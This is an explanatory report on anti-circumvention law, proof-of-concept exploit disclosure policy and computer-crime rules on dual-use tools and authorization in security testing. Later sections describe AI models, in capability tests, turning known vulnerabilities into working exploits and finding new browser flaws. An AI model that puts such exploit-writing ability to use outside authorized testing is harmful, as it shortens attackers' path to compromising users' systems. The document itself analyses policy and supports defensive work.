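In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects these technical measures. It treats breaking a protection and supplying the means to break it as separate offences.

- **The act.** Nobody may circumvent a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film.
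- **Tools for access.** Nobody may make, sell or distribute a tool for circumventing such a measure.
- **Tools for copying.** Nobody may make, sell or distribute a tool for circumventing a measure that protects a copyright owner's rights, such as a limit on copies. Section 1201 has no matching ban on the act, and ordinary copyright law decides whether the copying itself is legal.

A tool falls under the second or third ban if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. In 2000 a federal court used the ban on access tools to stop the hacker magazine *2600* from distributing DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The court applied the ban even though the magazine's readers might have had lawful reasons to copy a disc.

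Someone can violate section 1201 without infringing any copyright. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, stresses that bypassing an access control raises a different legal question from copying a work. Courts disagree about whether a violation must have some connection to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that the maker of a garage-door remote had not broken the law because its product had no reasonable connection to infringement. Another appeals court rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). It held the seller of a *World of Warcraft* bot liable for evading the game's anti-cheat software, even though players who used the bot did not infringe copyright.

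Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into section 1201. A programmer may bypass protection on a lawfully obtained program to make another program work with it. Other exceptions cover encryption research and security testing, though testing requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer. These exceptions are narrow. In the Sony BMG case, other researchers had found problems with the discs before Russinovich did, but they held back because they feared legal action under the DMCA.

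### The three-yearly exemptions

Congress also allowed for temporary exemptions to the ban on circumvention. Every three years the US Copyright Office hears evidence on whether the ban is obstructing lawful uses, and the Librarian of Congress then grants exemptions. In 2006 these included one for testing and correcting security flaws in copy-protected CDs, a response to Sony BMG's discs. The Librarian can limit an exemption to particular uses or users (Library of Congress, 2024), so an act of circumvention that is legal for a museum may be illegal for a shop.

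The current exemption for good-faith security research covers software in general. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner or operator of the system. Testing must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to improve security. The exemption does not protect researchers from liability under other laws, including computer-crime law.

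Repair exemptions cover vehicles, farm machinery, consumer devices and medical equipment, among others. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress added commercial food-preparation equipment in shops and restaurants, with support from federal antitrust regulators (Ritti, 2024, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*). The best-known beneficiaries were the owners of McDonald's ice-cream machines. Libraries, archives and museums may restore access to games whose servers have closed in order to preserve them. They still may not offer those games to researchers off the premises, because the Copyright Office rejected a proposal to allow it in 2024.

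The exemptions lift only the ban on bypassing digital locks. A restaurant owner may bypass the lock on an ice-cream machine, but a company that sells a tool for doing so may still be breaking the law. Owners who lack the skill to write their own tools may therefore be unable to use the exemption.

In the 2024 proceeding, researchers also asked for permission to bypass protections to study whether AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. The Copyright Office refused, saying the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. For example, an exemption from section 1201 would not reopen a researcher's account if a company had closed it for probing its chatbot.

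The NTIA, a federal agency that advises on the exemptions, had taken a different view. A Copyright Office official told IPWatchdog, in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the refusal did not comment on the policy behind the research, which was "not within the scope of 1201".

On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew every current Section 1201 exemption except the one for medical device repair (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opposition to that exemption led the Office to require a full new hearing of the evidence. It is one of ten classes open for comment until March 2027. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

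### European Union law

The EU's Copyright Directive of 2001 also bans circumvention and the trade in tools for it, but has no three-yearly review. If a technical measure blocks certain lawful uses, such as some copying by libraries, and the copyright owner offers no solution, the member state must provide one. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons asks for an EU-wide research exception that neither contracts nor technical protection could override.

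Computer programs come under a separate, more permissive directive. It targets the commercial supply of tools whose only intended purpose is circumvention, a narrower test than the American one. It also lets a lawful user decompile a program to make other software work with it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System v Belgium* that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors. In October 2024, in a case about cheat software that Datel had sold for Sony's PlayStation Portable, the same court held that software does not infringe the copyright in a game's program if it changes only the temporary values that the game keeps in memory.

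### Evidence for and against strict protection

Publishers defend DRM mainly by arguing that it reduces piracy. William Volckmann, an economist, studied 86 games that used Denuvo on the online store Steam between 2014 and 2022 and compared those that pirates had cracked with those they had not. A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After twelve weeks, a crack made almost no difference. Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove DRM "with minimal losses (and potential gains from consumers who strongly dislike DRM)", as quoted in heise online's *Games*.

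Volckmann had no sales figures, so he estimated revenue from user reviews and player counts. Because every game in the study used Denuvo, the results show what a publisher loses when the protection fails, but not how many customers Denuvo puts off. The findings support strict protection around a game's launch but give little reason to keep it for years.

The evidence on performance is weaker, consisting largely of players' complaints and comparisons between versions of a game that may differ in other ways. In 2021, Digital Foundry found that stuttering in Capcom's *Resident Evil Village* disappeared in a pirated copy without the protection. Capcom then released an update that it said optimized its anti-piracy technology. This shows that one implementation slowed one game, but not that DRM always does.

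The main argument for anti-cheat software is the size of the cheat market. Collins and colleagues estimate that 80 cheat-selling websites in Europe and North America take in between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year. They multiplied each site's traffic by its average price, assuming that between 0.7% and 4% of visitors buy. Payment records from a lawsuit against one seller showed 5,848 sales of a single cheat in 19 months, more than the upper estimate of 3,699. Lawsuits have not closed the market. Lavi Cheats went on selling cheats for other games after a judge awarded the game studio Bungie $6.7 million against it.

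Manufacturers usually defend locks on medical devices on safety grounds, warning that an outsider's faulty repair could injure a patient or leave a device open to hackers. But the US Food and Drug Administration concluded in 2018 that there was too little evidence to establish whether outside servicing posed a widespread danger to public health. The locks may also force hospitals to wait for the manufacturer while a machine sits unused.

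The Sony BMG case is still the best evidence for letting outsiders break protections, because the company did not disclose what its software did and independent researchers had to find out. The need for repair and preservation exemptions shows that locks can restrict owners who have no interest in piracy. Anthropic leaves game modding outside its cybersecurity classifiers. But much the same code for altering a game's memory can be used to modify a single-player game, which affects only its owner, or to cheat in an online match, which affects every other player.

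## Proof-of-concept exploits

The dispute over a proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit starts when it is published, whereas a game cheat harms other players only when someone uses it in a match. A researcher who posts a PoC isn't attacking anyone, but can't control who copies it. Rules about PoCs therefore depend heavily on how complete the code is and when it is published.

### From a description to a weaponized exploit

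Information about a flaw can take several forms. A description names the product and the type of error. A crashing input is a file or message that makes the program fail, which shows that the flaw exists but not that anyone can use it to take control. A harmless demonstration shows that someone can take control, traditionally by making the vulnerable program open the Windows calculator. A weaponized exploit reliably does something an attacker wants.

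| Form | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Knowledge of which systems to check | A place to start looking |
| Crashing input | Confirmation of the flaw and a simple test for a patch | A way to reach the faulty code |
| Harmless demonstration | Evidence of how serious the flaw is, and realistic activity to detect | A working method that still needs adapting |
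| Weaponized exploit | A realistic trial of the whole defense | An attack that is ready to use |

A PoC helps defenders in several ways. The software maker can run it to confirm a reported flaw, then run it again on the corrected program to check the fix. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says that some first patches were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. An administrator with hundreds of pending updates can start with those that fix flaws with a public PoC. Security companies can run the code in a laboratory, record the traces it leaves and write detection rules from them, although a rule that fits the published code too closely will miss a modified version.

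A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, whereas a crash or a description leaves more room for error. A failed attempt to write an exploit doesn't prove that the flaw can't be exploited. Expert advice on which patches to install first initially left out the Windows flaw that the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks later used.

The industry has no single boundary between a PoC and a weaponized exploit. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, gives the definitions in CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities. Earlier versions had four levels:

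- **Unproven:** no exploit code exists, or the exploit is only theoretical.
- **Proof of concept:** the code works in some situations and may need substantial changes by a skilled attacker.
- **Functional:** the code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists.
- **High:** the code works in every situation or spreads by itself, or an attacker needs no code because the method is widely known.

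The current version has only three levels, called "unreported", "proof-of-concept" and "attacked". A flaw moves to "attacked" when someone reports an attempt to exploit it or when a toolkit makes such attempts easier. Until then, a rough demonstration and code that works almost everywhere get the same rating. CERT/CC also publishes a scale for deciding which flaws to fix first, and its "public PoC" level includes the ready-made exploits in Metasploit. An AI company that allowed PoCs and banned weaponized exploits would have to write its own definitions of both.

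Some security companies distinguish proof-of-concept (PoC) exploits from weaponized ones. Nucleus Security's *Public PoC Exploits are a Clear Signal for Defensive Action* advises customers to give a flaw higher priority once a PoC exists, to treat a weaponized exploit as highly urgent, and to respond to active attacks as an emergency. In its three examples, attacks followed the PoC within hours to days. Nucleus chose cases that ended in attacks, so they show how fast attacks can follow a PoC but not how often they do.

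### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes the details after the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) has had time to fix it. The standard ISO/IEC 29147 tells vendors how to receive such reports and publish information about fixes. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors investigate and fix the flaws. ISO confirmed the current edition of 29147 in 2024 and plans to revise it (ISO, 2018).

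1. **Report.** The researcher sends the vendor a description of the flaw, often with PoC. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, suggests that vendors ask for a "minimized" PoC and acknowledge reports within, for example, two to three business days.
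2. **Deadline.** The two sides agree on a publication date, or the researcher sets one. If the vendor does not reply, the researcher can ask an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in.
3. **Patch.** The vendor confirms the flaw, decides how urgent it is and writes a fix. CISA recommends letting the researcher check the fix before release.
4. **Publication.** The vendor issues an advisory and a CVE, a standard identifier for the flaw. The researcher may publish technical details and a PoC at the same time or later.

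Google Project Zero adopted deadlines because its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. The team reports that under the deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 without a patch. These figures come from well-known researchers who report mostly to large vendors, so a volunteer project or a less prominent researcher might not get the same results.

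Google Project Zero answers the objection that publishing an unpatched flaw exposes users by arguing that the short-term effect on attackers is neutral. Its PoCs usually cover one link in a chain of several flaws, and an attacker must do substantial work to build the rest and make it reliable. Anyone with the skill to do that could probably find another flaw. The team accepts that criminals may quickly reuse a complete chain. Its defence of publication therefore depends on how much work it takes to turn a PoC into a weaponized exploit, and AI models are now reducing that work.

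### Shorter deadlines in 2025 and 2026

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed what it called a "90+30" policy. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing details so that users could install the update. If it missed the deadline, the team published on day 90, or granted up to 14 more days if a patch was nearly ready. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days.

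In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announced each report within about a week of making it. The announcement named the vendor, the product and the deadline, but included no technical details or proof-of-concept exploit.

Willis (2025), of Project Zero, explained that a fix often stalls between companies. A chip maker may have a patch ready long before phone makers include it in their updates, and with early notice the phone makers know to ask for it.

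On 13 November 2026 the team replaced "90+30" with a fixed publication date. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish every vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions remain for flaws under active attack, flaws that others have already made public and vendors that ask for earlier publication. The table applies each rule to two examples from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, leaving aside the exceptions.

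| Policy | Vendor patches on day 47 | Vendor patches on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (until November 2026) | Details on day 77, 30 days after the patch | Details on day 113, 30 days after the patch |
| 90 days (now) | Details on day 90, 43 days after the patch | Details on day 90, 7 days after the patch |
| 60 days (February 2027) | Details on day 60, 13 days after the patch | Details on day 60, 23 days before the patch |
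| 30 days (January 2028) | Details on day 30, 17 days before the patch | Details on day 30, 53 days before the patch |

Project Zero gives two main reasons for the change. AI models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw independently, and they help attackers work out a flaw from its patch. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one. Vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose users while companies were still speeding up their processes, and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has short-term benefits, so the team is phasing in the cuts.

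Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's own deadlines from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. The company will still negotiate longer periods for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. It will also keep withholding full technical details after a patch appears, but for 30 days instead of 45. Project Zero has dropped its equivalent waiting period.

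### GitHub and the Microsoft Exchange exploit

Researchers often publish PoCs on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in its Exchange email server that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already exploiting. A security researcher uploaded a PoC for the flaws to GitHub, which removed it. According to The Hacker News (2021), GitHub cited its ban on code for "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited."

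Many users suspected that GitHub had acted on behalf of its owner, whose product the code attacked. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* reports that GitHub said it had followed its existing policy. Others objected to the effect on defenders. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from studying the exploit and writing detections while attackers went on breaking into servers. Tenable also thought it foolish to assume that removing one copy would make the code unavailable.

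In April 2021 GitHub published a draft policy and asked for comments. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) separated "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research". The final version, announced in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permits dual-use code and assumes that the people who write it mean well. GitHub bans the use of its site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm", such as downtime or data loss. It may also step in when an ongoing attack uses GitHub to distribute an exploit or malware. Users can appeal removals.

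GitHub's March decision depended on the type of code and on whether attacks were under way anywhere. Since June 2021, GitHub has instead asked whether its own site is being used in an attack. Under this rule, the ProxyLogon PoC could probably have stayed up unless attackers were fetching it from GitHub during their intrusions. The rule suits a code host because GitHub can often see how people use a file after it is published, but an AI company has to decide whether to write the code before anyone has used it.

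### China's rules on publication

China took a much stricter approach in its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which came into force on 1 September 2021. Researchers generally may not publish a vulnerability before the vendor has released a fix. To publish earlier, they must agree with the vendor that it is necessary and report to the authorities first. When they publish, they must release the fix or other protective measures at the same time. The regulations also ban publishing or supplying tools made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities and endanger networks.

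GitHub restricts code mainly based on its effect, while China bans tools based on the purpose they were designed for. It is unclear whether the Chinese ban covers PoCs, because a researcher writes one to exploit a flaw but with the aim of getting it fixed, so a cautious researcher in China has good reason to publish nothing.

The regulations also control who learns of a flaw. A vendor must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and nobody may give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. The government therefore often knows about a flaw before a patch exists, and could use it for spying as well as defence. In December 2021 Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had reported Log4Shell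 to the software's maintainers, but the company had not promptly told the ministry. Western export rules on intrusion tools, by contrast, exempt vulnerability disclosure so that researchers can report flaws abroad.

### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164, or about 4%. Where code did appear, the median delay was two days, but a minority of very late exploits raised the mean to 91. Some types of flaw were much more likely than others to get an exploit, while a higher severity score raised the chance only slightly. Tenable found a similar pattern for functional exploits, with a median of three days after the CVE and a mean of about 21.

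*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, by the security research firm Cyentia, compares when exploit code appeared with what attackers did with it, for 473 vulnerabilities from 2019 that attackers exploited. By the day the CVE was published, exploit code was available for more than half of them and patches for over 80%. Organisations fixed half of their vulnerable machines within about a month of the patch. Cyentia judged that attackers had the advantage for about nine of the 15 months it examined, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code came out before the patch.

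Cyentia's later *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* tested the argument that publishing exploit code early pushes defenders to act faster. It used data on vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2020, drawn from nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines and other assets. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took about 10 days longer to fix the flaw.

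This is a correlation, and early publication may not have caused all of the difference. Easily exploited flaws in popular products attract both researchers and criminals, so attacks on them might have started early anyway. Sometimes code becomes public because a security company caught attackers using it, in which case the attack led to the publication. Fixes may also have been slower because some products are hard to update. Publishing PoCs for randomly chosen flaws could separate these explanations, but it would put real users at risk. Cyentia's results also compare code released before a patch with code released after it, so they support waiting for the patch but give little reason to withhold a PoC forever.

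The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. One of its inputs is whether exploit code is public. This is useful for prediction even if public code only marks flaws that attackers would have chosen anyway. The prediction is enough for an administrator deciding what to patch, but someone deciding whether to publish exploit code needs to know whether publication makes attacks more likely.

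Attackers don't always have to wait for publication, as more recent data show. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of these on or before the day the CVE came out, up from 23.6% in 2024. A PoC published after that day cannot have caused those first attacks. The share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026 (VulnCheck, 2026).

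Security companies disagree about whether attacks are getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but the number exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200. Its report on 2025 had described the timing as highly consistent with 2024. Rapid7 (2026) wrote that the time available to predict attacks "has collapsed". It counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That increase alone doesn't show that attacks are faster, but Rapid7 also found a shorter median time to listing. The dates on such lists show when someone recorded the evidence, which may be well after the first attack.

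### When a model can write the exploit

Even if a researcher publishes nothing, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a patched program, find what changed and work back to the flaw. Skilled reverse engineers have long done this by hand, so withholding a PoC mainly delayed people who lacked the time or skill. A model that does the comparison and writes the exploit removes much of that delay. Silvanovich now considers zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", and warns that withholding details after a patch creates a false sense of secrecy.

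That is an expert's judgment, but tests by AI companies suggest the same. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits in a controlled environment. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved security professionals, outperformed OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a harder test, with more of the target's protections switched on and less information about the flaw, the general model did best within the standard limit on steps, so specialized training isn't always necessary for this work.

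GPT-5.6-Cyber also found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could combine to get past one of its protective layers. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google. In its older defence of PoCs, Project Zero assumed that only a rare expert could find the missing links in such a chain, but an attacker with a comparable model might need much less skill.

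Withholding a PoC before a patch exists still delays attackers, because they have no corrected version to compare and must find the flaw themselves. That protection is weakening too, since Anthropic reports that different parties are finding the same flaws more often. Even a short notice that a report exists may become more useful to attackers, because knowing which product to search is more valuable when a model can search the whole product cheaply. Willis argued in 2025 that such a notice would not help them.

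Once a patch is out, withholding the PoC does little against a group with a capable model, but it may still slow criminals who rely on copying published code, like the Gentlemen ransomware gang. Anthropic's 30-day wait is about as long as organisations in Cyentia's data took to fix half of their vulnerable machines. During that wait, defenders also lack a published PoC for testing the patch and writing detections, although they too can ask a model to write one.

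Attackers have not used these abilities on most flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that the number of vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI tools. Writing an exploit is only part of an attack, and criminals still need a target worth the effort. Most patches will not lead to an exploit, but a vendor of widely used software should plan for one on the day of the patch.

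An AI provider that refuses to write a PoC faces much the same trade-off as a researcher who withholds one. The refusal delays only attackers who cannot get the code elsewhere, so the age of a vulnerability matters when a provider judges a request. It also hinders administrators who want to check that a patch works.

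## Authorization and intent in criminal law and security testing

Sharing an attack tool can be a crime even if nobody ever uses it, because many computer-crime laws punish people who make, sell or distribute programs for breaking into systems. A penetration tester and a thief may download the same program, so lawmakers have had to decide what makes one of them a criminal. The main international treaty, British law and German law differ on this.

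### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which countries began signing in Budapest in 2001, obliges its members to outlaw unauthorized access, interception of data, and interference with data or systems. Under Article 6, members must also make it a crime to produce, sell, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing any of the offences". A prosecutor has to prove both the program's design and the person's intent that someone will use it for such an offence.

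The drafters considered two simpler rules. A ban limited to tools designed exclusively for crime would have been nearly impossible to enforce, since almost any program has some conceivable honest use. A ban on any tool held by someone with criminal intent would have made intent the only test. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime (ETS No. 185) Explanatory Report* (2001) calls the word "primarily" a reasonable compromise and adds that this "alone will usually exclude dual-use devices". The explanatory report is not a binding interpretation of the treaty.

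Article 6 also excludes liability for making, sharing or possessing a tool for a purpose other than crime, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Authorized testing is only one example. The rule also allows an antivirus company to keep a collection of real malware, even though criminals designed every program in it.

### Section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act

Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, liability depends on a person's intent or belief, not on the tool's design. The section covers any "article", including any program or data in electronic form. It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer one "intending it to be used to commit" a computer crime or to help with one, or to supply or offer one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

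A person who obtains an article intending to use it for a computer crime also commits an offence. The 2006 version of this offence, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, covered people who obtained a tool to supply to others, and Parliament extended it in 2015 to those who wanted one for themselves.

The word "likely" in Section 3A causes the most trouble for people who publish tools. Suppose 10,000 people download a program and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it. Any particular copy is very unlikely to help a criminal, but the chance that at least one copy will is above 99.99%. Section 3A does not specify which of these probabilities matters. The Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the tool solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how widely people use it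 for honest work. Design purpose is therefore relevant again, but only as advice to prosecutors.

### Section 202c of the German Criminal Code

Germany introduced section 202c in 2007 to carry out Article 6. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". The maximum sentence was one year in prison until the German parliament raised it to two in 2015.

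The section left out the treaty's word "primarily", and the government made this worse by stating in its explanation of the bill that crime need only be one of a program's purposes. In September 2007 the magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against Germany's own IT security agency, the BSI, for promoting the password cracker John the Ripper, according to Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007). A commentary in The Register (2009) argued that the law had frightened legitimate researchers without reducing the spread of hacking tools.

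Three people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The first ran a penetration-testing company that used dual-use tools and malware from anonymous hacker forums. The second was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students security tools such as the network scanner nmap and knew that a few students had misused such tools. The third was a Linux user who worried that merely installing nmap was a crime.

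In BVerfG (2009), the court dismissed all three complaints because section 202c did not apply to what the complainants were doing. The section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing these crimes, and only if that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program's structure or in advertising that clearly targets illegal uses. It does not cover a program merely because it is well suited to crime, and the professor and the Linux user had shown only that their tools could be misused.

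The origin of the tester's malware suggested that its developers had written it for crime, but he was not liable under Section 202c. The section requires that a person prepare a crime, and his company broke into systems only with their operators' consent. On the prevailing view, a person who doesn't want a crime still prepares one if they expect someone to use the program for it and accept that outcome. But a court needs concrete evidence of that acceptance, so the tester could obtain malware from a dubious forum even if other visitors were probably criminals.

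The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had argued to the court that programs have no clear purpose of their own, because purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses them. The court answered this only in part by looking at the developer's intention, which works for a program with a known author and open marketing but less well for an anonymous program that many people have modified. It left the details to the criminal courts.

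### One password-recovery tool under all three laws

Suppose a programmer publishes a free tool that recovers forgotten passwords by testing many guesses. She describes it as an aid for administrators, and she knows that some strangers will use it to get into other people's accounts.

| Law | What a prosecutor must prove against her | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6, if a country copied it word for word | She designed or adapted the tool mainly for crime and intended someone to use it that way | Not liable |
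| Section 3A | She intended a crime, or believed the tool was likely to be used in one | Uncertain, because it depends on the meaning of "likely" |
| Section 202c | The tool or its marketing shows a criminal purpose, and she at least accepted that someone would commit a crime with it | Not liable |

An administrator who uses the tool with the employer's permission to open a former colleague's files breaks none of these laws. In Britain, a thief who downloads it to read a stranger's email commits an offence by downloading it. In Germany, section 202c does not cover the thief because the tool has a legitimate purpose, so the thief commits a crime only on getting into the account.

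If the programmer advertised the same code on a criminal forum as a way to read a partner's messages, she would probably be liable under all three laws. An AI model that helped her write the tool would have her description of it, but not any advertisement she posted later.

The British and German rules differ most in how they treat what a publisher knows. The Berlin professor knew that a few students misused the tools, but this did not matter in Germany because the tools had no criminal purpose. Under the British section 3A, the same knowledge would be evidence of what he believed. The German rule gives publishers more certainty, but it also means that someone who gives an ordinary tool to an obvious criminal can't be prosecuted under section 202c. Other German rules on helping with a crime may still apply if the criminal uses the tool.

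Companies that sell such tools noticed the ruling, among them Elcomsoft, which sells password-recovery software. *Password Recovery Tools Are Legal In Germany* (Korolkova, 2009) describes how Elcomsoft's staff had faced questions about the software's legality whenever they met customers at German trade fairs. The company had an obvious interest in the title's conclusion, but that conclusion fits the court's reasoning as long as the seller does not market its products for break-ins.

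### How testers document permission

The German tester escaped liability because his clients had agreed to the attacks, so professionals put such agreements in writing. A contract for a penetration test normally includes a scope, which lists the systems, network addresses and applications that the testers may attack, the dates of the test and anything off limits. A scope that named only "the company's network" could lead to disputes over whether it covered home computers, branch offices and rented servers.

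The rules of engagement describe how testers may work within that scope. They usually cover whether testers may trick employees with fake emails, whether they may risk a system crash, what they must do with any personal data they find, and whom they should call if something goes wrong. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing describes these rules as giving a test team authority to carry out defined activities without asking for permission each time. Testers who enter buildings also carry a signed letter with telephone numbers that a guard or police officer can call to check their story.

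Organisations can also give permission to people they have never met. In a bug bounty program, a company lists the systems open to testing and the methods it forbids, and pays anyone who reports a valid flaw within those terms. A vulnerability disclosure policy explains what testing the organisation allows and how to report a flaw, but usually offers no payment. Since 2020, CISA has required civilian federal agencies to publish such policies and to promise not to pursue legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow them.

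A public policy of this kind is easier to verify than a private contract because anyone can read it on the organisation's website. AI companies' usage policies also refer to authorization, and some providers check professional credentials. But a credential does not show that the owner of a particular system agreed to a test.

### Where permission runs out

Sometimes the person who signs the authorization for a security test has no right to give it. In September 2019, police in Adel, Iowa, arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building's security and had signed the authorization, but the county owned the courthouse, and the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorize a break-in. Prosecutors charged the two with burglary and dropped the case months later.

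Cloud computing creates the same problem. A company that rents space on a cloud provider's machines can authorize attacks on its own applications, but not on the provider's equipment or on other customers who share it. Amazon and Microsoft let customers test many of their own cloud resources without prior approval. Both restrict tests that could overload the service, and neither the customer nor the tester may target anyone else's data. A tester therefore needs to follow both the client's scope and the provider's rules.

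Software from other companies complicates a test even when it runs on the client's own computers. The client can let testers attack its installed copy of a product, but the product's licence may forbid reverse engineering, and the product may depend on a server that belongs to the supplier. If the testers find a flaw in a widely used library, every other user is at risk too, but a confidentiality clause can stop the testers from warning the library's maintainers unless the client agrees.

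Testers working on the listed systems can still exceed their authorization. A password found on a client's server may open a business partner's network, where the client has no authority. Permission to show that a customer database is exposed does not necessarily include permission to copy it. Good rules of engagement require testers to stop and call the client in both cases. British law supports this caution because consent must cover access "of the kind in question", not just access to the computer.

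Permission also has to come before access. In 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign confidentiality agreements that described the episode as research. A jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of covering up the breach. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and rejected his argument that the agreements had authorized the hackers' access after the fact.

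### Protection for good-faith researchers

Many researchers test systems without the owner's permission. They may notice that a web address exposes other people's records, or find a flaw in a product from a company with no disclosure policy. Their protection depends on lawmakers and prosecutors accepting good intentions, combined with limits on what researchers do, as a partial substitute for authorization.

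In May 2022, the US Justice Department changed its policy for the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Federal prosecutors should now decline a case if the evidence shows that the accused did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research from the research exemption to section 1201, including its conditions on avoiding harm and using the results for security. Someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

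This policy guides prosecutors but does not change the law. It gives researchers no defence in court, does not bind state prosecutors and does not stop a company from suing. A later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

Portugal went further in December 2025 by writing an exemption into its cybercrime law. Researchers commit no crime if they act only to find flaws they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They must report a flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix. They may not seek profit beyond normal professional pay. The law also rules out methods including phishing, installing malware, stealing passwords and overloading a service, whatever the researcher's motive. The exemption therefore depends on intent, effect and technique, and researchers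 can check most of the conditions in advance.

German law protects the publisher of a dual-use tool better than the person who uses it to look for flaws. In 2021 a programmer investigating a fault for a client found a password in Modern Solution's software. The password opened a database with details of hundreds of thousands of online shoppers, and he helped make the problem public. In 2024 a court fined him €3,000 for spying on data, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. The 2009 decision did not cover his case, because it concerned tools and he had entered a system without its owner's consent.

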